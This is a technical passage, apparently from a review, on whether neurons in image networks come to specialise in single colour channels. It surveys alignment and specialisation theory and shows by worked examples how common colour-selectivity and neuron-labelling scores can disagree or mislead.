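| Without sky | Engine only | Beak only |
| With sky | Sky plus engine, minus some beak | Beak minus engine, plus some sky |

The neurons differentiate in both versions. But with the opposing signal added, neurons that had read one input read three, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. This result describes only the end of early alignment. Later in training, oscillation can make a network rely less on the sky, which might undo some of the mixing.

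### How far the alignment results reach

The argument so far treats the network's output as exactly zero. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for starting weights that are small but not infinitesimal. Their theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, trained in vanishingly small steps. The starting weights must be below a threshold that depends on the data, and each neuron's output weight must be at least as large as the length of its input weight vector. The data must also not be specially arranged, which rules out exactly perpendicular examples such as the pure colours, although that case is simple enough to solve by hand.

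As a neuron with a positive output weight turns, it increases a quantity that, with labels of +1 and −1, equals its total response to positive examples minus its total response to negative ones. The main theorem also requires this quantity to have no saddle points, where a neuron could linger for an arbitrarily long time. Data with two inputs per example never produce saddle points, but data with more inputs can.

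In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), Min, Mallada and Vidal calculated how long alignment takes under a stricter assumption about the data. Any two examples with the same label must be positively correlated, and any two with different labels negatively correlated. Raw images can't satisfy this, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are their products. To test the theory on handwritten 0s and 1s, they first subtracted the average image from each example. They then trained 50 neurons from starting weights of around one millionth. The neurons lined up with one digit or the other after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall substantially at around 3,000. The alignment then weakened, perhaps because the digits met the assumption only approximately.

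The theorem requires much smaller starting weights than this. Its upper limit on their size shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of examples grows, so it would be extremely small for a dataset of ordinary size. The experiment suggests that the limit is stricter than necessary, at least for an easy task.

Alignment also gives many neurons the same role. In Min and colleagues' setting, the layer ends up using roughly two directions, however many neurons it has. Boursier and Flammarion note that most studies that follow such networks through all of training find one or two directions, and one study finds four. With so few directions, a layer of a thousand neurons would contain hundreds that are near-copies of each other.

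This can be harmful, as Boursier and Flammarion show with an example very close to the |s| task. They used three points, with s near −1, 0 and 1 and correct answers near 1, 0 and 1, and gave every neuron a bias. The bias acts as an extra input equal to 1 on every example, so the two outer points share an input. Every neuron that has a positive output weight and isn't silent turns towards that shared input, and together these neurons behave as one. Training ends at the best straight-line fit, which for these points is roughly a constant 2/3. Two neurons could fit the points exactly, but training doesn't find that solution even with infinitely many neurons. The ReLU pair therefore emerges from small weights in the version without a bias but not in this one, and the bias is the only important difference between them.

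Large image networks do not meet most of these conditions. They have many layers and ordinary starting weights, and their training uses steps large enough to reach the edge of stability. Boursier and Flammarion cite experiments in which something similar to early alignment appeared in more complex networks on real data. However, *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a mathematical review, describes the extension of the theory to deeper ReLU networks as "widely open".

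### When similar neurons split up

Early alignment explains why neurons share roles. In an older line of work, researchers study when neurons that start out sharing a role take on separate ones. They train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which has fixed random weights. Because they know every weight in the teacher, they can measure how closely each student neuron matches each teacher neuron.

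Saad and Solla solved this problem for networks with one hidden layer in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. Their solution tracks the input weights during training on a stream of new examples, and becomes exact as the number of inputs grows. In the standard version, both networks are soft committee machines, which sum their hidden neurons' responses with fixed weights.

Training in these models typically passes through a plateau, which *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* describes as a stage at which the student can't yet break the symmetry between its hidden neurons. Two neurons with identical input and output weights receive identical gradients, so gradient descent alone would never separate them. Random starting weights make the neurons slightly different, and these differences eventually grow until each student neuron matches a different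 teacher neuron.

The labels in this setting come from a fixed rule, so examples with the same input always have the same label. The neurons still separate, so differentiation does not require opposing signals.

Inoue, Park and Okada showed in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that the more alike the teacher's neurons are, the longer gradient descent takes to break the symmetry between the student's neurons. If this result carries over to real images, red and orange detectors should take longer to separate than red and blue ones.

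How specialisation develops also depends on the type of neuron. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, found that ReLU neurons specialise gradually as the training set grows. With more than three sigmoidal neurons, whose response levels off at both ends, specialisation appears suddenly, and poor unspecialised solutions persist even for very large training sets.

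Width seems to be less of an obstacle. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), networks with 10 hidden neurons and networks with a million followed the same learning curve after leaving the plateau.

In these models, however, the teacher is itself a sum of neurons, so each student neuron has a correct signal to find. Nobody knows whether the rule that connects photographs to labels can be written as such a sum. The models' inputs are also random numbers, without the structure of images. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) extends the approach to very wide layers but keeps the random inputs and fixed output weights, and leaves deeper networks to future work.

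### The effect of starting weights

Starting weights can determine whether a student network with more neurons than its teacher specialises. Researchers had thought that this depended largely on the activation function. They had concluded from Goldt's (2019) study of such students, *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, that sigmoidal networks specialise and ReLU networks don't. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose the starting weights carefully and produced the reverse, with a ReLU student that specialised and a sigmoidal one that didn't.

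"Specialised" here means that one neuron carries a signal while the others stay idle. Exclusive specialisation means that a neuron carries only one signal, even if other neurons carry it too. Ten neurons that all respond only to red would therefore be exclusive but not specialised in the sense used here.

Jarvis and colleagues explain the effect as a race. In their simplest model, two linear neurons learn the same task, and each learns at a rate governed by

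k = √(4s² + λ²)

Here s is the strength of the relationship to be learned, and λ is the square of the neuron's output weight minus the squared length of its input weight vector. The starting weights set λ, and training doesn't change it. With s = 1, a neuron with λ = 0 has k = 2 and one with λ = 3 has k = 3.6, so the second learns faster. As it learns, it removes the error that the slower neuron would have learned from. If it finishes before the slower one gets started, it learns the whole task alone.

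They then trained ReLU and sigmoidal student networks with two hidden neurons on a teacher network with one. For both activation functions, unequal initial output weights did more than anything else they varied to make one neuron dominate.

Jarvis and colleagues also tried the idea on pictures of coloured 3D shapes. The network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructed the picture from them. When they made the weights in the early layers smaller and those in the readout layer larger, each number tended to track fewer properties of the scene, and the reconstructions were about as good as before. They describe this evidence as preliminary, but it suggests that two networks trained on the same images, with the same opposing signals, could differ in how specialised their neurons are.

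### Rotation and the cost of activity

None of this explains why a signal should line up with a single neuron rather than some other direction. In a linear layer, nothing favours single neurons, because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the activations. Penalties on the sum of squared weights or activations don't change this, because a rotation leaves those sums the same.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that each neuron should carry a single signal if activations can't be negative and the network minimises their energy, the average sum of their squares. Suppose two independent signals each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, but a neuron that carries their sum needs a bias of 2, because both signals can reach −1 at once. The larger bias raises the neuron's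 activity on every example, so mixing the signals uses more energy.

Their first theorem applies when the signals are independent and have equal variance and the same symmetric range, each neuron is a linear function of the signals plus a bias, and the total variance of the neurons is fixed. Under these conditions, each neuron carries at most one signal in every lowest-energy solution. A second theorem extends this result to networks that receive mixtures of the signals, provided that the mixing is a scaled rotation or close to one and the network can reconstruct its input perfectly.

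As published, the second theorem didn't state that the neurons had to be linear. Whittington and colleagues later corrected this and gave a counterexample, which uses the same kind of ReLU pairs as the |s| task. In each pair, one neuron carries the positive part of a signal and the other carries the negative part, so neither needs a bias. The table gives the energy of four ways to represent two signals spread evenly between −1 and 1. In each case, the squares of the readout weights add up to 4.

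| Neurons | Energy |
|---|---|
| Linear, one signal each | 1.33 |
| Linear, an equal mixture of both signals each | 2.33 |
| ReLU pairs, one signal per pair | 0.67 |
| ReLU pairs, an equal mixture of both signals per pair | 0.67 |

The ReLU pairs use half the energy of the best linear neurons, but they use the same amount whether or not they mix the signals, so a rotation again leaves the energy unchanged. The construction that best supports the conjecture's claim about differentiation therefore also removes this theory's argument for exclusivity.

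The remaining support for non-linear networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers and penalties on activity and weights. When the inputs were a rotation of six independent signals, neurons in every layer learned to favour a single signal. When the researchers cubed each input, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones separated the signals. They attribute this to the early layers having to undo the distortion first. Failing to find single-signal neurons in the first layer of an image network would therefore not rule them out in later layers.

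Colour channels are not independent, so the first theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) removed the independence assumption in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*.

### Range matters more than independence

The argument about biases applies even to dependent inputs, as long as they sometimes reach their extremes together. A mixed neuron then needs a bias large enough for those moments, however rare, which makes it inefficient. If the inputs never reach their extremes together, a smaller bias is enough and mixing can be more efficient.

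Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact condition for linear neurons that can't be negative, use as little energy as possible and allow perfect reconstruction. For red and blue values r and b, each shifted to average zero, and a possible mixed neuron with weights u and v, it reads

(lowest value of ur + vb)² + 2uv × average of rb > (u × lowest r)² + (v × lowest b)²

The left side is the energy used by mixing, and the right side is the energy used by separate neurons, leaving out terms common to both. If the inequality holds for every genuine mixture of the two, each neuron in the lowest-energy representation carries one channel. If it fails for even one mixture, at least some neurons in the lowest-energy representation are mixed.

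Three small datasets illustrate this. Both channels range from −1 to 1. The two costs are for a red-minus-blue neuron, with weight 1 on red and −1 on blue.

| Colours in the dataset | Average of rb | Cost of mixing | Cost of separating | Cheapest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with both channels at 1 or both at −1, and 10% with one at 1 and the other at −1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | One channel each |
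| The same, but the 10% have one channel at 0.5 and the other at −0.5 | 0.875 | −0.75 | 2 | At least some mixed |
| One channel at 1 or −1 while the other is at 0, all equally often | 0 | 1 | 2 | At least some mixed |

In the first dataset, the red and blue channels are strongly correlated, but giving each its own neuron is still more efficient because strong red sometimes occurs without blue, and strong blue without red. Muting those rare colours makes mixed neurons more efficient, even though nine in ten examples stay the same. In the third dataset, the channels are uncorrelated, but mixed neurons are more efficient because the channels never reach their extremes together.

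Dorrell and colleagues proved the general version of the first case. If every combination of the signals' extreme values occurs in the data, giving each signal its own neuron is optimal, even when some combinations are much more common than others. In one test, removing a single data point from a dataset changed the best representation from one with separate neurons for each signal to one with neurons that mix signals.

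They also tested the idea on non-linear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a single pixel lit up in a simple image, and the network had to report which region it was in and where it was within that region. When they removed extreme combinations of the two answers, the neurons became much more mixed. Adding correlations without removing any combinations had less effect, even when it made the two answers just as informative about each other. Networks that learned to compress realistic images showed the same pattern.

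So a correlation between colour channels isn't enough to predict mixed neurons. One would have to look at the most saturated colours in the dataset to see whether each channel reaches its extremes independently of the others. Very rare colours might not matter, though, because when Dorrell and colleagues let the network give up some accuracy to use less energy, the best representation ignored very improbable points.

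This condition doesn't depend on labels, so the prediction is the same for two datasets with the same colours, even if colour causes constant conflicts between labels in one and none in the other. In a classifier, labels could still affect which signals the network keeps, but such conflicts play no part in the theory.

It also relies on constraints that ordinary training may not impose. Image classifiers usually have ReLUs and are often trained with a penalty on large weights, but rarely with one on activity. In the pixel task, the hidden layer separated the two signals when Dorrell and colleagues required non-negative responses and penalised both activity and weights, but not without these constraints.

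## Choosing the signals and measuring a neuron's response to them

A theorist can specify the signals in a model, but a researcher studying a network trained on photographs has to choose which signals to test for before measuring anything. For colour, the researcher needs signals besides the obvious red, green and blue channels, because those three mostly rise and fall together in photographs.

### Brightness dominates the channels

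Suppose the red, green and blue channels each have a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.9. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are the variances along three perpendicular directions. One direction is brightness, the equal mixture of the three channels, which has a variance of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. The variance along any direction perpendicular to brightness is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Brightness therefore accounts for 2.8 of the total variance of 3, or 93%, and differences between channels account for the remaining 7%.

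Real photographs come close to this. ChainerCV, a software library for image networks, includes eigenvalues computed from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The eigenvalues are 0.2175, 0.0188 and 0.0045. The direction with the largest eigenvalue weights the three channels almost equally. The second direction contrasts red with blue and nearly ignores green. The third is perpendicular to both, so it must contrast green with magenta, the combination of red and blue.

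Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, found a similar arrangement in 12 natural scenes, mostly foliage. They recorded a full spectrum at every pixel, calculated how strongly it would excite each of the three types of cone in the human eye, and took the logarithms of these responses. The direction of greatest variation was again overall brightness, followed by yellow against blue and then red against green.

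| | Brightness | Larger colour difference | Smaller colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented channels, correlation 0.9 | 93% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet pixels | 90% | 7.8% (red against blue) | 1.9% (green against magenta) |
| Foliage scenes, cone responses | 96% | 4.1% (yellow against blue) | 0.04% (red against green) |

The foliage figures are for the logarithms of cone responses, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The red-green difference varies so little in foliage because the two types of cone involved are sensitive to largely the same wavelengths. But a direction with little variance can still be useful. For example, a ripe tomato differs from the leaves around it mainly in its balance of red and green, even though that balance varies little across whole scenes.

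These correlations can mislead anyone who tests only for the raw channels. In the invented example, a brightness neuron's response has a correlation of 0.97 with each of the red, green and blue channels, so whichever channel came out slightly ahead in a given set of images would look like the neuron's speciality. A neuron that computes red minus green has a correlation of only 0.22 with red and −0.22 with green, so it would seem to have little to do with colour, although it responds only to colour. The candidate signals therefore have to include brightness and the differences between channels, so that each neuron can be matched to the signal that fits it best.

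### Reading red and detecting red

The list of signals also needs hues because a neuron that responds only to the red channel responds just as strongly to yellow, magenta and white as to red, as the plain patches of colour at the start showed. Subtracting the green channel removes the response to yellow and white, but not to magenta. To respond to red and none of the others, a neuron needs weights something like (1, −1, −1) on the red, green and blue channels.

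That last neuron depends on all three channels. A neuron therefore can't specialise in red in both ways, because one that depends only on the red channel will also respond to white. Anyone who claims that training produces "a neuron for red" has to specify which kind they mean.

The measures below treat this distinction differently. To compare them, we compute each one for the three neurons introduced at the start: the red-channel neuron (1, 0, 0), the red-minus-green neuron (1, −1, 0) and the brightness neuron (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Their biases are zero unless stated otherwise.

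### Reading first-layer weights

In the first layer, a researcher can look at the weights directly. One useful summary splits the three weights at each pixel into their average, which responds to brightness, and the remainder, which responds to colour differences, then compares the sums of squares of the two parts. For the red-channel neuron, the average part is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the remainder is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), with sums of squares of ⅓ and ⅔. By this measure, the neuron is one-third brightness and two-thirds colour, the red-minus-green neuron is all colour, and the brightness neuron is all brightness.

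A neuron's weights show how it would respond to any input, but not which inputs it actually gets. In the invented example, brightness has 28 times the variance of any colour difference, so it accounts for 93% of the variance in the red-channel neuron's response. Brightness can matter even when a neuron's weights nearly cancel it out. A neuron with weights (1, −0.8, 0) has less than 1% of its squared weight on brightness, but brightness accounts for 19% of the variance in its total before the ReLU.

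Many training programs shift and rescale each colour channel before the network receives it. Unless the researcher corrects for this, equal weights don't mean equal sensitivity to the original channels.

Beyond the first layer, a neuron's weights apply to other neurons' responses rather than to colours. In *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2016) therefore worked from inverted versions of the filters. They grouped neurons by the colour axes these inverted filters defined and proposed a first index of colour selectivity. Most later methods instead show the network images and record the neurons' responses.

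### Tuning curves

Harris and colleagues borrowed their procedure from experiments on single cells in animals:

1. Show the network a black image and record the neuron's response as its baseline.
2. Show it a uniform patch of each whole-number hue around the colour wheel, with saturation 1 and lightness 0.5, converted to red, green and blue values.
3. Plot the response against the hue. This is the tuning curve.
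4. Class the neuron as opponent if the curve crosses the baseline, as non-opponent if it departs from the baseline in one direction only, and as unresponsive if no hue changes the response.

Six hues are enough to show how the three neurons behave. Each neuron has a baseline of zero, and the figures are totals before the ReLU is applied.

| Neuron | Red | Yellow | Green | Cyan | Blue | Magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
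| Red channel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red minus green | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brightness | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The ReLU turns the two negative totals into zeros, so all three neurons are classed as non-opponent. A bias of 0.5 would make the red-minus-green neuron opponent. Harris and colleagues use the total before the ReLU to find the hue that inhibits a neuron most, since many hues may tie at zero after the ReLU. Using that total to classify neurons as well would separate the red-minus-green neuron from the other two.

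Clipping also weakens one of their controls. They found no opponent neurons in networks with random weights, and took this as evidence that training produces opponency. But if the biases start at zero, as they often do, every neuron's response to a black image is zero, and no ReLU response can fall below that. Such a network couldn't contain an opponent neuron whatever its weights were. In a more informative control, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as those of a trained network. Some opponent neurons appeared, but without the trained networks' organisation by layer.

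The brightness neuron's curve goes up and down, so the neuron appears to prefer yellow, cyan and magenta. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, an earlier version of the work, describe the patches as equal in luminance because their lightness is always 0.5. But lightness in this colour system is the average of the largest and smallest channel values, so it ignores the middle one. At the same lightness, yellow's channel values add up to twice red's. Patches with the same sum of channel values would give this neuron a flat curve. Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, took a related precaution when testing whole layers by including a set of ten hues in a circle at constant lightness in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally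 different to people.

The choice of black as the baseline matters just as much. Against a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), red raises the red-channel neuron from 0.5 to 1 and cyan lowers it to 0, so it becomes opponent. The brightness neuron also becomes opponent, because it moves between 0.33 and 0.67 around a baseline of 0.5. The red-minus-green neuron still has a baseline of zero and is now the only one of the three that isn't opponent. A reported percentage of colour-opponent neurons is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the baseline.

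Uniform patches can also miss colour neurons. For example, a filter that covers two neighbouring pixels, with RGB weights (1, −1, 0) on the left and (−1, 1, 0) on the right, responds strongly to a border between red and green. On a uniform patch the two halves cancel, so its response equals its baseline for every hue and the procedure classifies it as unresponsive. The same happens in deeper layers to a neuron that responds to a red wheel but not to red alone. Harris and colleagues accept that an unresponsive neuron may be tuned to something complex, and advise caution about the deeper layers.

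They apply no tolerance when comparing a response with the baseline, because each neuron has its own scale and a fixed margin would treat neurons unequally. The drawback is that a dip of a thousandth below the baseline counts the same as complete silence. The depth of the dip relative to the neuron's range would be worth reporting alongside the class.

### Comparing colour images with grey ones

Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell proposed a different kind of measure in 2018, which starts from photographs. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, set out the procedure. First find the N image patches that activate the neuron most. Then convert the same patches to grey, measure the responses again, and calculate

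colour selectivity = 1 − (sum of responses to the grey patches) / (sum of responses to the colour patches)

A neuron that responds equally to the versions with and without colour scores 0, and one that responds only to the version with colour scores 1. Zini and colleagues call a neuron highly colour selective if it scores above 0.25 and basically colourblind if it scores below 0.1. They based these cut-offs on Rafegas and Vanrell's analysis.

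For the three neurons, let the grey version of a patch have the average of its channel values in all three channels. The red-minus-green neuron scores 1, because any grey contains as much green as red. The brightness neuron scores 0, because the conversion leaves the average unchanged. The red-channel neuron's score depends on which patches happen to activate it most. If they are all pure red, each response falls from 1 to ⅓ and the index is 0.67. White patches activate it just as strongly, though, and don't change at all when they turn grey. In photographs, where high red values mostly occur in bright, nearly colourless places such as clouds, white patches would probably outnumber red ones. With 90 white patches and 10 red ones among the top 100, the index is

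1 − (90 × 1 + 10 × ⅓) / 100 = 0.07

which puts the neuron in the colourblind group. Of the three, the neuron that tracks a single colour channel is the one this index may miss.

A change in bias can also make the index give different kinds of neuron the same score. With a bias of 0.5, the red-minus-green neuron responds 1.5 to red and 0.5 to grey, so its score falls from 1 to 0.67. The red-channel neuron also scores 0.67 on pure red patches, although it ignores green rather than subtracting it.

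The index uses only the patches that excite a neuron most, so it can't show which colours inhibit the neuron. It also doesn't identify which colour excites the neuron most. A neuron that responded to saturated colours of any hue would score as highly as one that responded only to red.

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, also compare colour with greyscale images, but define colour-sensitive neurons by a change in average activation. They measure a neuron's preference for particular hues separately, with single-hue images. If the three channels have the same mean over a dataset, converting the images to grey raises some of the red-channel neuron's responses and lowers others but leaves their average unchanged, so comparing averages can also miss a colour neuron in this way.

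### An angle in colour space

An earlier index, from *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017), is based on the image patches that activated a neuron most. The researchers took up to 100 of these patches, keeping only those that produced at least 70% of the neuron's maximum response. They averaged the patches pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those with stronger activations, and called the result the neuron feature. They then found the main direction in which the colours in this average image vary, giving more weight to pixels where the patches agree, and measured its angle to the brightness axis. Dividing the angle by 90 degrees gives an index from 0, for an image that varies only in brightness, to 1, for one that varies only in colour.

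A one-pixel average image has no variation to measure, so each of the three neurons needs a second input pixel. Giving that pixel the same weights with the opposite sign makes each neuron an edge detector. If the channels vary independently, the red-channel neuron's average image is red on one side and lacks red on the other, while green and blue are the same on both. The colour therefore changes along (1, 0, 0), which is 54.7 degrees from the brightness axis (1, 1, 1), so the index is 0.61.

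With a correlation of 0.9 between channels, a place with more red usually has more green and blue too. The average change across the edge becomes (1, 0.9, 0.9), the angle shrinks to 2.9 degrees, and the index drops to 0.03, even though the neuron's weights haven't changed. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Red channel | Red minus green | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of squared weights on colour | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
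| Tuning class, black baseline, zero bias | Non-opponent | Non-opponent | Non-opponent |
| Tuning class, black baseline, bias 0.5 | Non-opponent | Opponent | Non-opponent |
| Colour against grey, pure red patches | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour against grey, top patches mostly white | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| Angle index, independent channels | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Angle index, correlation 0.9 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

All the indexes give consistent results for the red-minus-green neuron and the brightness neuron, but they differ on the red-channel neuron, which is the one the conjecture predicts. On photographs, both image-based indexes would group it with the brightness neurons. A low count of colour-selective neurons is therefore only weak evidence against single-channel neurons. Nor is a high count strong evidence for them, because neurons that respond to colour differences score highest.

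Averaging the patches causes another error. Rafegas and colleagues point out that a neuron whose top patches have different colours gets a greyish average and a low index. They intend this, because the index measures selectivity for one specific colour. But a neuron that responded only to red and cyan things would also have a grey average, because the two colours cancel. The comparison with grey patches would give the same neuron a high score, so a large gap between the two indexes may mean that a neuron prefers more than one colour. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) measured colour tuning with both natural images and synthetic versions of them, which makes the result less likely to depend on a coincidence among the top photographs.

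### Scores based on labels

Other scores apply to any property that a person can label, such as a colour, object or texture. They all compare the neuron's responses to images with and without the label.

*Class selectivity*, which Ari Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares two averages:

(average with the label − average without it) / (average with the label + average without it)

*Precision* is the share of a neuron's most activating images that have a given label. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes develop object detectors. It counted a neuron as a detector if people gave the same label to more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most.

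*All-or-none separation*, also known as localist selectivity, is the strictest of these. Every image with the label has to activate the neuron more than every image without it.

A small test set could contain equal numbers of the eight colours whose channel values are each 0 or 1, with the label "red" applied only to pure red.

| Score for "red" | Red channel | Red minus green | Brightness | Weights (1, −1, −1) |
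|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.22 | 1 |
| Precision among the strongest responses | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-none separation | No | No | No | Yes |

The red-channel neuron rightly scores poorly, because it isn't a red detector. If the label were changed to "full red channel", without any change to the neurons, all three of its scores would be perfect and the neuron with weights (1, −1, −1) would fail the separation test.

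A second measure is also called "class selectivity" but works differently. Rafegas and colleagues count the number of classes, M, among a neuron's N top images and calculate (N − M)/(N − 1). A neuron whose 100 top images come from 40 classes scores 0.61, so a value that sounds fairly selective can describe a neuron whose top images have little in common, at least judging by their labels.

### How far the scores disagree

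In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several scores to the same neurons in AlexNet, an early and much-studied image network. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and examined about 5,200 neurons in its last three hidden layers. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in the three layers achieved all-or-none separation.

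One neuron shows how this can happen. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, and its class selectivity was 0.92. Both scores suggest a butterfly detector, but the top 60 left out 95% of the set's 1,241 monarch butterflies, and 72 of them didn't activate the neuron at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more butterflies but also more of the other images. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised informedness, which is the share of butterflies above it minus the share of other images above it. At that threshold, informedness was 0.82, but over 99% of the images above it weren't butterflies.

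Much of the contradiction arises because butterflies are rare. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the butterflies and 8% of everything else, which also gives an informedness of 0.82. It lets through about 1,100 butterflies and about 57,600 other images. Class selectivity doesn't reflect this, because it compares averages. The butterflies' mean activation was about 39, so a score of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 for the other images. That mean is low because most of those images produce no response, even though tens of thousands do.

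If pure reds are rare in a dataset, the 60 images that activate a neuron most can all show red things even though the neuron fires mostly for things that aren't red. For example, it might respond very strongly to red and moderately to wheels. The wheels would then not appear in the top 60, and anyone looking only at those images would conclude that the neuron responds to only one signal.

Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximisation, which searches for an artificial image that excites a neuron as much as possible. They used a second network to generate realistic-looking images this way and asked volunteers whether the images in each set of 100 had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output neurons, but for only 4% and 3% of the neurons in two hidden layers. For one hidden neuron, people saw dogs in the generated images and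 the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". A synthetic image shows what could drive a neuron to an extreme, which may not resemble what the neuron usually responds to.

Another method, Network Dissection, tests filters for both colours and objects. Its photographs come with maps of where each concept occurs, so the map for red covers every red pixel. The method compares each map with the places where a filter is active and scores the overlap by intersection over union (IoU). For red, this is the number of pixels that are both red and active, divided by the number that are red, active or both. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04.

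An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose red covers 5% of all pixels and a filter is active on 5% of them. If the two were unrelated, 5% of the active pixels would be red and the IoU would be 0.026. The filter reaches 0.04 once 7.7% of its active pixels are red, so it can meet the threshold even when more than 90% of them aren't. Gale and colleagues checked the three neurons with the best IoU for buses in three networks. On average, images of buses activated these neurons more than other images did, but none reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required, and one had no buses among its top 60 images.

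Gale and colleagues conclude that hidden layers contain no object detectors. That conclusion depends largely on how strictly a detector is defined, which they acknowledge is partly a matter of terminology. Their results also concern objects, not colours, and a neuron could fail as a butterfly detector because it responds to something simpler, such as orange next to black. Still, for colours as for objects, high precision or high class selectivity doesn't establish exclusive specialisation, since a neuron can have both and still respond mostly to other things.

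### Checking the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 scores can distinguish a correct description of a neuron from one that is too narrow or too broad. They used neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the concept's labels. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many. Both changes make the description worse, so a good score should fall. A score passed if it fell by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

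The problem affects even a perfect red detector, one that responds with 1 to the 100 red images in a set of 10,000 and with 0 to the rest.

| Score | Correct labels | Half of the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Class selectivity | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Difference between the two averages | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

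Precision doesn't notice the extra labels, because all of the images that activate the neuron still have one. By this score, "red" and "red or any of 100 random pictures" describe the neuron equally well. In the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, the extra labels didn't lower this score for a single neuron. (They call it recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Gale and colleagues use that word for the share of butterflies above a threshold.)

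The difference between averages has the opposite weakness. It barely changes when half the labels disappear, and it passed the missing labels test for only about 60% of neurons. Class selectivity is the same difference divided by the sum of the averages. Oikarinen and colleagues did not include it, but the table shows that it does worse. Doubling the number of labels halves both the average for labelled images and the sum of the averages, so the score stays at 1.

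Only five scores passed every test: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The last two combine the share of images activating the neuron that have the label with the share of labelled images that activate the neuron. Most of the failures came from rare concepts, because the many images that neither have the label nor activate the neuron dominate the score. Saturated colours are usually rare in this way.

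Even correlation failed when the researchers calculated it from a skewed sample. Half of the sample came from the 0.2% of inputs that activated the neuron most, and the other half was random. This kind of sampling is commonly used to save effort. The extra labels then lowered the score for only about 60% of neurons. The images that activate a neuron most can suggest what it responds to, but testing that guess requires a sample that represents the whole dataset.

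In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is mostly known in advance, such as those in the output layer. They checked how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88. Precision, in the sense used here, reached 0.67, and the difference between averages reached 0.70.

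IoU passed the tests even though Network Dissection, which relies on it, produced the doubtful bus detectors. These results are compatible because IoU can rank a good description above a worse one, but with a threshold of 0.04, Network Dissection accepts the best available description even if it is poor.

### Testing the candidates against each other

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests are not sufficient for colour because they make descriptions worse by adding or removing labels at random, while the wrong descriptions that matter for colour are closely related signals, such as brightness in place of the red channel. Correlation would give a red-channel neuron a score of 1 for the red channel and 0.97 for brightness, and a little noise could easily reverse that order.

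A researcher can separate them by fitting the neuron's response as a weighted sum of all three channels. If the neuron is linear over the range tested, the fit recovers its weights even when the channels are strongly correlated. The fit gives (1, 0, 0) for the red-channel neuron and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for the brightness neuron. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the fit is an approximation, and the researcher would also need to record how much of the response it explains and use only images for which the ReLU doesn't set the response to zero.

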